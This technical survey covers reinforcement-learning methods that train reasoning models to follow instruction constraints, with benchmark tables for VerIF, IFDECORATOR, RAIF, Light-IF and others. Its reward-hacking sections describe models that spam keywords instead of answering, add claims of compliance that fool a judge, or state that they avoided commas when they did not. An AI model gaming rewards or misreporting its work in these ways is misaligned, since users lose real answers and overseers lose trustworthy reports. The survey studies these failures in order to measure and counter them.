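IFEval then measures how well the model follows constraints it has practised, and IFBench measures how well the training carries over to new ones. The separation is not perfect, because both the training list and IFBench include placing a keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence. The table shows percentage scores before and after training. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

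| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

The last three rows are the most relevant to reasoning models. Pyatkin and colleagues used a template to prompt these base models to reason before answering, and allowed them 10,240 tokens. After training, they scored 2 to 9.5 points higher than their instruction-tuned counterparts on IFBench, but slightly lower on IFEval. Reasoning may therefore help with unfamiliar constraints when the reward covers constraints, although the two groups also differ in earlier training and allowed length.

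More varied training data also helped. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Models trained only on sentence limits of 20 to 40, for example, did worse on limits below 20 than models trained on a wider range.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer. Starting from the same model and prompts, GRPO scored 89.65% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67%. On IFBench the scores were much closer, at 30.6% and 29.3%, so nearly all of GRPO's advantage in this comparison was on constraints the models had practised in training.

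Tülu 3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, fell from 84.3% to 83.2%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 2.3 points. General answer quality fell far more. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, the score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Pyatkin and colleagues report no programming test.

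The Qwen2.5 base model scored 15.3% on GSM8K after learning to reason from constraint rewards alone. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute its low scores to the lack of other post-training. They don't report its GSM8K score before this training, so it is unclear whether the constraint rewards lowered it.

### Adding a judging model

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check constraints on length, format and keywords. Code can't determine whether an answer has a formal style, so the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges the remaining constraints.

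Before training, they tested this split on pairs of answers, where the checker had to pick the one that better followed the instruction. Code alone chose correctly in 48.6% of cases, QwQ-32B alone in 37.4%, and the two together in 58.1%, so even the combined checker often failed to identify the better answer. Ties probably count as errors, which would explain the figures below 50%.

The training set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To avoid impossible combinations, Peng and colleagues started from existing answers and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write constraints that each answer already met. A script derived the length limits from the answers. About 78% of the constraints need the judge.

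The reward averages two scores,

$$R = \frac{H + S}{2},$$

where $H$ is 1 if the answer passes every code check and $S$ is 1 if the judge finds every other constraint satisfied. An answer in the right style that exceeds its word limit earns 0.5.

Peng and colleagues trained R1-Qwen-7B and a version of Tülu 3 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Scores in the table are percentages. SysBench tests whether models follow standing instructions in a system prompt, Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level math problems, and BBH covers varied reasoning tasks.

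| Test | R1-Qwen-7B | With VerIF | Tülu 3 SFT | With VerIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, hard accuracy | 59.9 | 75.6 | 68.4 | 84.5 |
| FollowBench | 53.9 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 68.6 |
| SysBench | 16.9 | 26.5 | 33.2 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 35.0 | 33.6 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| BBH | 21.5 | 32.2 | 67.4 | 67.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 22.0 |

With VerIF, R1-Qwen-7B gained 15.7 points on IFEval and improved on GSM8K, but lost 1.4 points of accuracy on Omni-MATH. This is a much better trade-off than any of the length limits offered. There is no score for the model before it learned to reason, so we don't know how much of its lost instruction adherence the training restored. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size, offers a rough comparison. R1-Qwen-7B with VerIF beat that model's 71.5% on IFEval but stayed below its 65.9% on FollowBench.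 Peng and colleagues did not test programming.

Some of the gain extends to constraints the model wasn't trained on. In *PARIF*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested the VerIF version of R1-Qwen-7B on IFBench. It scored 23.81%, compared with 10.88% for the original model.

VerIF seems to have improved Tülu's general answers while IF-RLVR made them worse, but the two methods were applied to different versions of the model. Peng and colleagues used VerIF on a version with no preference training and a low AlpacaEval score, while Pyatkin and colleagues used IF-RLVR on one that already had preference training. After training, the two models had similar AlpacaEval scores, 22.0% and 21.3%. This match is only approximate, because the two groups' measurements of the same starting model differ by several points.

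Both kinds of check contributed. Tülu scored 84.5% on IFEval with the full method, 74.7% with code checks alone, and 76.2% with the judge alone, covering only its own constraints. It scored 81.7% when QwQ-32B judged every constraint. Using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger judge that doesn't reason at length, gave 76.9%.

The judge, QwQ-32B, ran on eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step's time. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter replacement on its judgements. The replacement needed one GPU and 120 seconds per batch, and Tülu trained with it reached 80.0% on IFEval.

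### Answers that ignore the question

*Reward hacking* is earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. One prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues asks how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximise daily profit, and what that profit would be. The response must also contain at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections.

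On a problem about how much a shop should cut its price, the trained model repeated the required keywords in bold ("call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder", "interview"). The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan a day, but the printed output contains no calculation. A reward that counts words, keywords and highlights gives this output full marks and a correct 300-word solution a lower score.

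The problem goes beyond isolated cases. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade answers against the requests with the constraints removed. Answers written before the constraint training got higher grades on both IFEval and IFBench, although they satisfied fewer constraints. Checking the final number would catch the flower-shop output, but most everyday requests have no single right answer to compare with.

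### Adding a preference reward

Pyatkin and colleagues' countermeasure brings in a *preference model*, which has learned from comparisons between answers to score how good an answer is overall. If $V$ is the constraint reward and $S$ the preference score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

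The threshold of 7 is close to the preference model's average score. With a single constraint worth 1, a good answer that satisfies it earns 2, keyword spam earns 0.5, and a good answer that breaks the constraint earns 0.

Training therefore discourages spam only when the group also contains a better answer. In a group with rewards of 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, the spam's 0.5 falls below the mean of 0.625. If no answer is both good and compliant, the rewards might be 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the spam gets the full advantage of 1.73. This is most likely with hard constraints, which few honest answers satisfy.

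On Tülu 3, the preference reward brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6%, recovering 84% of the loss. But IFEval fell to 86.1% and IFBench to 30%, so the model kept only 45% of its gain on practised constraints and 24% of its gain on new ones. The run also used fewer samples per prompt, which may explain part of the difference. Pyatkin and colleagues give no mathematics score for this run.

### Intent checks and trip wires

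*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a check called *IntentCheck*, in which a judging model, usually Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, decides whether the response does what the user wanted. The reward is 1 if the response passes both IntentCheck and every constraint check, and 0 otherwise. A response that hacks the constraint checks, for example with keyword spam, therefore gets no reward if it fails IntentCheck.

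An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal when every sample fails, so the choice of prompts matters. Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt each instruction eight times and kept those it satisfied at least once but no more than half the time. If an instruction was too easy, they added constraints and tried again. This left 3,625 training prompts. When they also trained on instructions the 32B model had never satisfied, the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 4.62 points lower.

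To measure hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote *trip wires*, trap prompts with an obvious shortcut. A prompt might ask for a blog title in double angular brackets, and a program checks whether the response has the literal word "title" between the brackets. The *hack rate* is the share of these prompts on which the response matches at least one known shortcut. They kept the results out of the reward because a model trained against the trip wires could learn to avoid those patterns and hack in other ways.

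Training with scripts as the only checkers pushed the hack rate as high as 65.74%. When prompted for the sentiment of a restaurant review, in capital letters with some words in italics, a model trained without IntentCheck wrote "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY". GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model did not prevent hacking. Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%.

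Training without IntentCheck reached 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model trained with it. Some of the adherence that other methods report could therefore come from reward hacking, since IFEval doesn't test whether a response answers the request. Trip wires can also miss hacking, because they detect only shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

The table shows scores in per cent before and after training with the full method. HumanEval tests short Python programs.

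| Model | IFEval, hard accuracy | FollowBench | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.18 → 85.40 | 63.26 → 64.27 | 97.20 → 97.00 | 93.29 → 95.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.64 → 83.73 | 52.01 → 56.08 | 73.38 → 73.68 | 85.37 → 84.15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.48 → 87.43 | 62.61 → 66.76 | 81.00 → 81.48 | 90.24 → 88.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.94 → 80.22 | 53.47 → 56.49 | 49.70 → 49.50 | 71.34 → 71.95 |

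Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the four, passed 12 more IFEval prompts after training and solved one fewer MATH-500 problem, a drop of 0.2 points in accuracy. The gain was small and may not extend beyond familiar constraints. Mu and colleagues found that the trained model scored 26.19% on IFBench, below the original's 31.01%. Guo and colleagues took their code-checked constraints from IFEval's types, which would explain why the model improved on IFEval but not on IFBench.

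Llama's average over 12 general tests rose by 1.13 points, but its GSM8K score fell from 83.70% to 79.30% and its BBH score from 67.94% to 58.74%. On FollowBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 60.67% to 73.33% on format constraints but fell from 57.60% to 48.80% on content constraints. The content result comes from only 125 prompts, but it is consistent with the model still favoring format over content.

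Guo and colleagues also removed mathematics, programming and logic problems from the training data because their judge had no reference answers for them. Keeping those problems lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's general average from 67.18% to 62.40% and its IFEval score by 4.43 points. Attaching constraints to mathematics problems therefore seems risky unless the reward also checks the solution.

### Rubrics for constraints that code cannot check

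Many requirements don't fit a fixed list of constraint types. A user planning a trip might ask for hikes sorted by duration, with two trails from the previous reply replaced. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns such a request into a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no questions written for that prompt, such as whether those two trails are gone. A judging model answers each question, and the response gets a reward of 1 only if every answer is yes.

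This extends the reward to tone, conditional instructions and anything carried over from earlier turns, but a model now both writes and checks the constraints. He et al. trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics, using thousands of examples written by human experts. Its agreement with the experts' criteria rose from 0.639 to 0.790 on the F1 scale, where 1 is a perfect match. They trained another copy as the judge, and its agreement with human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728.

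They then used these rewards to train a third copy of Maverick. On AdvancedIF, their benchmark of 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics, the share of responses that satisfied every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The MultiChallenge score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, and the IFEval score barely changed (89.9% to 90.0%).

The all-or-nothing reward did better overall on AdvancedIF than rewarding the share of criteria met, which scored 53.6%. On instructions carried over from earlier turns, though, rewarding the share scored higher, at 64.4% against 56.4%. He et al. also report 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores they list for it average 52.8%.

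A judge that reads the whole response gives the model a new way to hack the reward. In early runs, Maverick added statements that it had followed all the instructions, and the judge sometimes accepted them as true. He et al. added two questions to every rubric, asking whether the response was free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and whether it was complete. They report that this fixed the problem, but they support the claim with example responses and don't report how often hacking occurred.

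They did not measure mathematics or programming, and they did not train a dedicated reasoning model. The closest evidence for such a model comes from VerIF, which also used a judge for most of the constraints. In that work, R1-Qwen-7B lost 1.4 points on olympiad-level mathematics.

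## Training the model to plan for and check constraints

A reward that scores only the finished answer leaves the model free to reason in any way that works. Two methods from 2025, RAIF and Light-IF, are meant to improve the reasoning as well. Both are based on the observation that models often repeat the constraints in their reasoning without working out how to satisfy them. Each method raised a small model's adherence by more than ten points. However, much of that gain came from imitating a few thousand good examples, and neither group separated the effect of better reasoning from that of more practice with constraints.

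### Reasoning that repeats the request

In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Yulei Qin and colleagues found that prompting models to reason step by step made them worse at following complex instructions. They blame superficial reasoning, in which the model simply paraphrases the instructions.

Paraphrasing an instruction helps little when one part of it depends on another. For example, a prompt might require the reply to a customer review to be an apology of under 50 words if the review is negative and two sentences of thanks otherwise. A model can restate both rules correctly without determining which one applies.

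*Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same habit in models already trained to reason, and calls it lazy reasoning. In its example, a user asks for an article of exactly ten sentences about the sounds of a city at night, with "light" or "lights" as the third word of the fourth sentence. Qwen3-32B's reasoning trace lists the requirements and includes a reminder to check them all, but contains no draft of any sentence.

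In its trace, Wang and colleagues' own model, Light-IF-32B, plans to use "under the neon lights" in the fourth sentence, counts the words, and finds that the third is "neon". It then rewrites the sentence to begin "Under neon lights". They call the planning *preview* and the counting *self-checking*.

They say lazy reasoning is prevalent but don't report how often it occurs. Senthil Kumar's results offer some support, since Qwen3 models often wrote about a counting rule in their traces and then broke it.

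### How RAIF filters out empty reasoning

Qin and colleagues' method, RAIF, first breaks down complex instructions into types of constraint and the ways they combine, such as in parallel, in sequence or in branches. This produced about 13,000 training instructions. RAIF then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using rule-based rewards for satisfying the constraints.

Such a reward does not measure whether the reasoning contributed anything. If the model would have satisfied a word limit anyway, an empty paraphrase before the answer still receives the full reward, and GRPO makes that paraphrase more probable. RAIF therefore also has the model answer without reasoning, compares the two rewards, and filters out training samples in which reasoning did not increase the reward.

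For example, if an answer scores 0.8 both with and without reasoning, the trace didn't improve the score and the model should not learn from it. If the answer scores 0.8 with reasoning and 0.4 without it, the trace may have helped. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison to label prompts for their classifier, which decides when to reason, while RAIF uses the comparison to decide which reasoning to reinforce. Chance differences between the two answers affect both uses.

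The filter can only select from what the model already writes. If the model has never planned around a constraint, the filter has nothing to keep, so RAIF also trains the model to imitate outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model.

### What RAIF gained

RAIF's best-known result is that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained an average of 11.74 points over its direct answers across seven instruction benchmarks. Because the gain is measured against direct answers, the share restored is above 100%. Small models have a lot of room to improve, so larger ones may not gain as much.

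Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same 13,000 instructions raised the same model's average by 9.06 points, 77% of the full gain. The reinforcement learning and the filter together can therefore account for only the remaining 2.68 points.

The ablations, which remove or add one part of the method at a time, make the parts look more effective than they are. Their baseline is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompted to reason step by step, which scored 68.28%, while the same model scored 72.58% when it answered directly. A variant could therefore appear to gain 4.30 points by undoing the harm done by the prompt.

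In one sample output in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, the model plans to avoid commas, uses them in its answer, and then states that it avoided them. Mu and colleagues list such inconsistencies between reasoning and answer among the weaknesses of existing methods. A trace that looks careful is therefore weak evidence that the model checked its answer.

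### How Light-IF collects careful traces

Wang and colleagues began with about 1,000 simple prompts, mostly Chinese, and used a language model to expand them to 10,000. They paired each one with five different sets of constraints, which made 50,000 prompts. A program can check all the constraints, such as the number of sentences or how often a keyword appears.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model attempt each prompt ten times and discarded the prompts it always failed, since many were probably impossible. About 20,000 remained. From these they took about 10,000 easy prompts, with pass rates between 10% and 90%, and 2,000 hard ones, with pass rates between 5% and 10%. Ten attempts can't measure a pass rate of 5%, so they presumably made more attempts on the hard prompts.

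They next needed examples of careful reasoning. To get them, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning and rewarded it for length as well as adherence. Let $R_c$ be the score for satisfied constraints, $L$ the length of the response and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. The length reward uses the factor

$$\gamma(L) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\pi L / L_{\max})\big),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as the response grows. A response that reaches the maximum length gets −2. A shorter one gets a bonus of $2R_c\,\gamma(L)$ if its constraint score is at least 0.2, and a penalty of $\gamma(L)$ if the score is lower. A response with $R_c = 1.4$ earns a bonus of 0.41 at a quarter of the maximum length and 1.40 at half. A response that fails nearly everything loses more the longer it is.

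Wang and colleagues rewarded both length and adherence during training, whereas Fu and colleagues tried capping length. Wang and colleagues report that responses grew longer as the constraint score rose, and that previewing and self-checking appeared without explicit instruction. Because the training rewarded both, their rising together doesn't show that length improved adherence.

They then collected responses to the 20,000 prompts and filtered them with three tests. The answer had to satisfy every constraint, as checked by a program. The trace had to be at least 1,000 tokens long, and ChatGPT-4o had to rate the answer's fluency at least 8 out of 10. The grading prompt includes the example of an answer that scatters stray n's to meet a quota for that letter, so the fluency test should remove some cases of reward hacking. Of the responses that passed all three tests, they kept the 2,000 with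 the longest reasoning.

The filter in this pipeline selects long traces that end in compliant answers, on the assumption that longer reasoning is more thorough. Some of these traces may be long for other reasons, such as repeated drafts of the content. No step in the pipeline tests whether a trace includes planning for the constraints or checking them.

Wang and colleagues made two versions of this set. One contains only responses from the small model they had just trained, and the other adds responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.6.

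### Imitation that leaves room to explore

The next step was to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the 2,000 examples. As a side effect, ordinary fine-tuning lowers the model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, which leaves few differences for GRPO to learn from in the reinforcement learning that follows.

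Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train on only some of the tokens in each batch. For the token at position $t$, let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the example's token and $H_t$ the entropy of its prediction. They rank tokens by

$$s_t = -\log p_t - 0.8\,H_t$$

and train on those with the highest scores. By their description they use 80% of the tokens, although their formula, read literally, keeps only the top 20%.

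The score is high when the model confidently predicts a token other than the one in the example. If the model gives the example's token a probability of 1% and puts the other 99% on a single alternative, $s_t$ is about 4.56. If it splits its probability equally among ten tokens, including the example's, $s_t$ is only 0.46. If it already gives the example's token 99%, the score is slightly below zero. Training therefore concentrates on what is new to the model in the examples and mostly leaves unchanged its predictions where several tokens are plausible. Early in training, the selected tokens often came from passages of planning or checking.

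### The reinforcement learning stage

In the final stage, the model trains on the easy prompts and then the hard ones. Each satisfied constraint earns a small reward that depends on how difficult the constraint is. An exact number of sentences is worth 0.20, a single upper or lower word limit 0.05, and a required opening 0.02. Satisfying every constraint earns another 1.00.

Suppose a prompt asks for exactly ten sentences, 120 to 150 words and a fixed opening. A word range this narrow is worth 0.20, so a perfect answer earns 1.42 and one that misses only the opening earns 0.40. The large bonus encourages the model to meet every constraint, while the small rewards still separate a near miss from a complete failure. When Wang and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward instead, the reward rose slowly and accuracy on held-out prompts stagnated.

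They also added a term that keeps entropy up during this stage. It uses the quantity

$$\operatorname{Cov}_t = \big(\log p_t - \overline{\log p}\big)\big(A_t - \bar A\big),$$

where $p_t$ is now the probability of the token the model wrote, $A_t$ is its advantage, and the bars mark averages over the batch. The value is high for a probable token in a successful answer, or for an improbable one in a failed answer. In both cases, the GRPO update makes the model more certain. The added term rewards entropy mainly at those tokens, where the loss would otherwise be greatest.

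Wang and colleagues used only Chinese prompts in this stage. They report that training cost about $342 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and $2,800 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

### How much adherence Light-IF adds

The table compares each trained model's scores, in per cent, with those of the model it started from. CFBench covers varied constraints and uses a model as the judge. SuperCLUE-CPIF is a strict Chinese test. The "Zero" model learned only from examples the small model itself generated.

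| Model | IFEval, hard accuracy | IFBench, hard accuracy | CFBench | SuperCLUE-CPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.7 | 27.5 | 68 | 8.1 |
| Light-IF-1.7B-Zero | 83.6 | 37.5 | 72 | 23.2 |
| Light-IF-1.7B | 85.6 | 37.1 | 72 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 36.4 | 82 | 23.4 |
| Light-IF-32B | 91.7 | 56.5 | 85 | 57.5 |

Light-IF-32B's gain of 20.1 points on IFBench, or about 60 of 300 prompts, is the best evidence that the training carries over to new constraints. The gain on SuperCLUE-CPIF is larger, but more than 100 of the original prompts came from earlier SuperCLUE evaluations, so the benchmark may resemble the training data.

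The small model mostly did not need stronger teachers. Their examples added two points on IFEval and nothing on IFBench, though they helped more on SuperCLUE-CPIF. This matters because Mu and colleagues consider dependence on teacher models another weakness of existing methods.

The results also contrast with those of Li and colleagues, who found that using only a prompt to elicit self-reflection lowered the scores of the smallest models they tested. Very small models may be able to use a checking routine once they have been trained on it.

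Wang and colleagues did not test the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, so their results don't show how much of the loss from reasoning Light-IF recovered. Senthil Kumar's measurements allow a rough comparison. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-1.7B's IFEval score by 3.52 points and Qwen3-32B's by 2.22, while Light-IF added 15.9 and 8.3 points, respectively. The gains are about four times the losses, so most of the improvement goes beyond recovering what the models lost from reasoning.

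### Better reasoning or more practice?

Wang and colleagues trained several variants of the 1.7-billion-parameter model to see what each part contributed. The scores below are percentages from before the final round on hard prompts.

| Training | IFEval, hard accuracy | IFBench, hard accuracy | SuperCLUE-CPIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-1.7B) | 69.7 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
| Selective fine-tuning only | 78.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
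| Reinforcement learning with length reward only | 80.4 | 32.7 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 76.2 | 31.0 | 13.5 |
| Selective fine-tuning, then GRPO | 77.6 | 32.3 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO with entropy term | 79.5 | 31.0 | 16.6 |
| Selective fine-tuning, then GRPO with entropy term | 84.5 | 34.4 | 23.1 |

Fine-tuning on the 2,000 examples accounts for 8.7 of the 14.8 points gained on IFEval, so a small set of good examples produced much of the gain, as with RAIF. On SuperCLUE-CPIF, however, fine-tuning alone slightly lowered the score, and only reinforcement learning raised it, so copying the style of careful traces may not be enough when constraints are strict.

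The entropy controls also made a large difference. Replacing both with ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO lowered the model's IFEval score by 8.3 points. But these comparisons vary the training method, so they don't show whether previewing or checking causes the improvement.

One result does suggest that the traces are useful. Wang and colleagues trained a fresh Qwen3-1.7B, without rewards, to imitate 2,000 examples from their reinforcement-learning model. It scored 79.7% on IFEval, close to that model's 80.4%, and did slightly better on IFBench, so the examples alone produced nearly all of the improvement. But the examples also contained compliant answers, and the model may have learned from those as well as from the reasoning.

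Fine-tuning also changed the model's wording. Wang and colleagues listed the tokens at which the model was least certain, which often mark choices about what to do next. Only 15% of the list stayed the same after fine-tuning, and words related to planning and checking replaced many of the old entries. This shows that the model adopted a new style of reasoning, but a model can write about a check without carrying it out, as in RAIF's comma example.

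Other work suggests that practice may explain much of the gain. VerIF, which rewards only the outcome and does nothing specific to improve the reasoning, raised R1-Qwen-7B's IFEval score by 15.7 points, almost exactly as much as Light-IF raised Qwen3-1.7B's. The models and data differ, so the match may be a coincidence. The developers' project page, *Light IF*, reports that a later 14-billion-parameter version outperforms Light-IF-32B, and attributes this mainly to curriculum learning, which sets the order of the training prompts.

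A fairer test would be to train two copies of a model with the same prompts, rewards and amount of training, but let only one reason before answering. Another would be to delete the checks from Light-IF's traces before the model writes its answer. If adherence stayed the same, the checks would not be helping the model follow instructions.

### Accuracy on other tasks

Wang and colleagues report no results on mathematics, programming or general knowledge. All four of their benchmarks test instruction following, so it is unknown how much accuracy Light-IF loses on other tasks, if any. Its reinforcement learning rewards the model for satisfying constraints but never checks whether an answer is correct or fluent, since the fluency test applies only to the 2,000 examples. Light-IF's score rose modestly on CFBench, where a judging model also considers requirements that programs can't check. The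 model is therefore unlikely to be producing nothing but keyword spam, but the rise is little evidence of how well it does contest mathematics.

Qin and colleagues tested RAIF on mathematics and general benchmarks. But several of the changes they report for mathematics do not match their averages, so the loss in accuracy has to be calculated from the averages.

The missing measurement for Light-IF would be easy to make, because its 32-billion-parameter model and the Qwen3-32B it came from are both public. Anyone with the hardware could run both on the same mathematics problems, with and without constraints.

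## Rewarding constraints and correct answers together

One way to protect accuracy during constraint training is to add problems with known solutions and reward correct answers as well. A self-supervised method from Fudan University and Ant Group does this, and so does PARIF, from the Harbin Institute of Technology. PARIF shows the trade-off more clearly because its developers measured the same models before training and after each of its two stages. Training on constraints alone lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score by about six points, and a second stage that included mathematics recovered them.

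### A reward made from the model's own answers

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, wanted to train reasoning models without a stronger model as teacher or judge. They took 3,000 simple instructions and had GPT-4o write five constraints for each. From these they built a curriculum of 13,570 prompts, with up to five prompts per instruction. The first prompt has one constraint, the second has two, and so on. The prompts with fewer constraints matter because a model that never satisfies five at once may still satisfy one or two.

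Programs check constraints such as JSON format. For style, tone and the like, Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on labels that cost nothing to produce. Let $c_k$ be the $k$-th constraint and $o_k$ the response to the prompt with the first $k$ constraints. The model saw $c_k$ when it wrote $o_k$ but not when it wrote $o_{k-1}$. They therefore label $o_k$ as satisfying $c_k$ and $o_{k-1}$ as failing it, without anyone reading either response. The classifier $f(o,c)$, which estimates the probability that response $o$ satisfies constraint $c$, learns by minimising

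$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log\big(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k)\big)\big].$$

One of their instructions is to identify the main emotion in a sentence, and its fourth constraint is to write in the style of a psychological evaluation report. They use the response to the prompt with all four constraints as an example of that style and the response to the prompt without the fourth as a counterexample.

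Some of these labels must be wrong, since a response can be formal without anyone having asked for formality. The errors seem to do little harm. Ren, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Instructions are all you need* that the classifier was right on 85.3% of held-out cases, compared with 86.1% for one trained on human labels.

The reward for a response is the average of its scores on each constraint. If a program finds that the response meets one constraint and fails another, and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that it meets two more, the reward is 0.5. To preserve the model's reasoning ability, Ren and colleagues added 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, which make up about a third of the training prompts. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. But these problems carry no added constraints, so the model never has to answer correctly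 and follow added constraints on the same prompt.

"Self-supervised" describes the labels better than the whole method, because GPT-4o wrote the constraints and the classifier is a separate Qwen2.5 model that also scored models from other families. The classifier's main advantage is speed. In the 2026 tests, it scored a group of responses with five constraints in 0.3 seconds, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B took 37 seconds. QwQ-32B was still the better judge when it scored each constraint separately. R1-Qwen-7B reached 51.1% on FollowBench after training with QwQ-32B's scores and 49.1% with the classifier's.

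### Adherence up, contest mathematics slightly down

The table gives Ren and colleagues' 2025 results in per cent, before and after training. They made Qwen2.5-7B-R by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,361 constrained instructions, with reasoning traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested only two of the four models on mathematics and science.

| Model | IFEval, hard accuracy | FollowBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
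|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 38.1 → 54.0 | 22.7 → 26.4 | – | – | – |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56.7 → 65.8 | 41.7 → 49.1 | 51.2 → 49.9 | 38.7 → 36.0 | 49.1 → 50.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.9 → 83.5 | 60.4 → 63.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-R | 71.9 → 83.7 | 49.4 → 52.7 | 8.9 → 8.2 | 6.0 → 5.2 | 33.8 → 34.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B-R is one of the few models for which the share restored can be calculated properly, because its scores before it learned to reason are also available. Learning to reason had lowered its FollowBench score from 55.1% to 49.4%, so the method restored

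$$\frac{52.7 - 49.4}{55.1 - 49.4} = \frac{3.3}{5.7} \approx 58\%.$$

On ComplexBench the same calculation gives 121%. On IFEval there was nothing to restore, since the original model had scored 71.5%. Learning to reason probably did so little damage because Claude's traces were about satisfying constraints.

Ren and colleagues conclude that their method maintains general abilities, and R1-Qwen-7B's average over six general tests was 52.0% both before and after. But that average combines a gain on a logic test with losses of 1.3 and 2.7 points on the two AIME tests. Qwen2.5-7B-R also lost a little on both AIME tests. Any one of these four drops could be chance, but together they suggest a small real decline. In the 2026 paper, Ren and colleagues say that improving either instruction following or reasoning often worsens the other.

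It is also unclear how much the mathematics problems helped, because every version of the training included them. The experiments that removed other parts of the method measured only adherence. Removing the curriculum, for instance, lowered R1-Qwen-7B's loose prompt-level score on IFEval by four points.

One printed example shows what the constraint reward can miss. The prompt asks for a poem about a curious cat with a title in double angular brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas, and tells the model not to forget other punctuation. R1-Qwen-7B failed this prompt before training. After training, it wrote a titled poem with no commas but also no full stops, which makes the sentence limit easy to meet. The poem received full marks. The reward does not measure the quality of responses to everyday requests.

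### PARIF's first stage

In PARIF, Mu and colleagues multiply the reward for constraints by a score for answer quality. Stage I uses 16,000 everyday questions, and a program can check every constraint.

The weight of each constraint depends on how often the model already satisfies it. If the model writes $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a prompt, the weight of constraint $c_i$ is

$$\lambda_i = 1 - \frac{1-\delta}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\text{Check}(y_j, c_i),$$

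where Check is 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The margin $\delta$ is the lowest weight a constraint can have. Mu and colleagues set it to 0.7 and draw 16 answers, so a constraint that no answer satisfies has a weight of 1.00. At eight passes the weight is 1 − 0.3 × 8/16 = 0.85, and at 16 it is 0.70.

Suppose a prompt requires lowercase, no commas and exactly four bullet points, and 16, 8 and 2 of the answers satisfy these constraints, respectively. The weights are then 0.70, 0.85 and about 0.96. An answer that satisfies the first two constraints scores (0.70 + 0.85)/3 ≈ 0.52, while one that satisfies the first and third scores (0.70 + 0.96)/3 ≈ 0.55. Equal weights would give both answers 0.67. The dynamic weights therefore make training slightly favour the constraint that the model satisfies least often.

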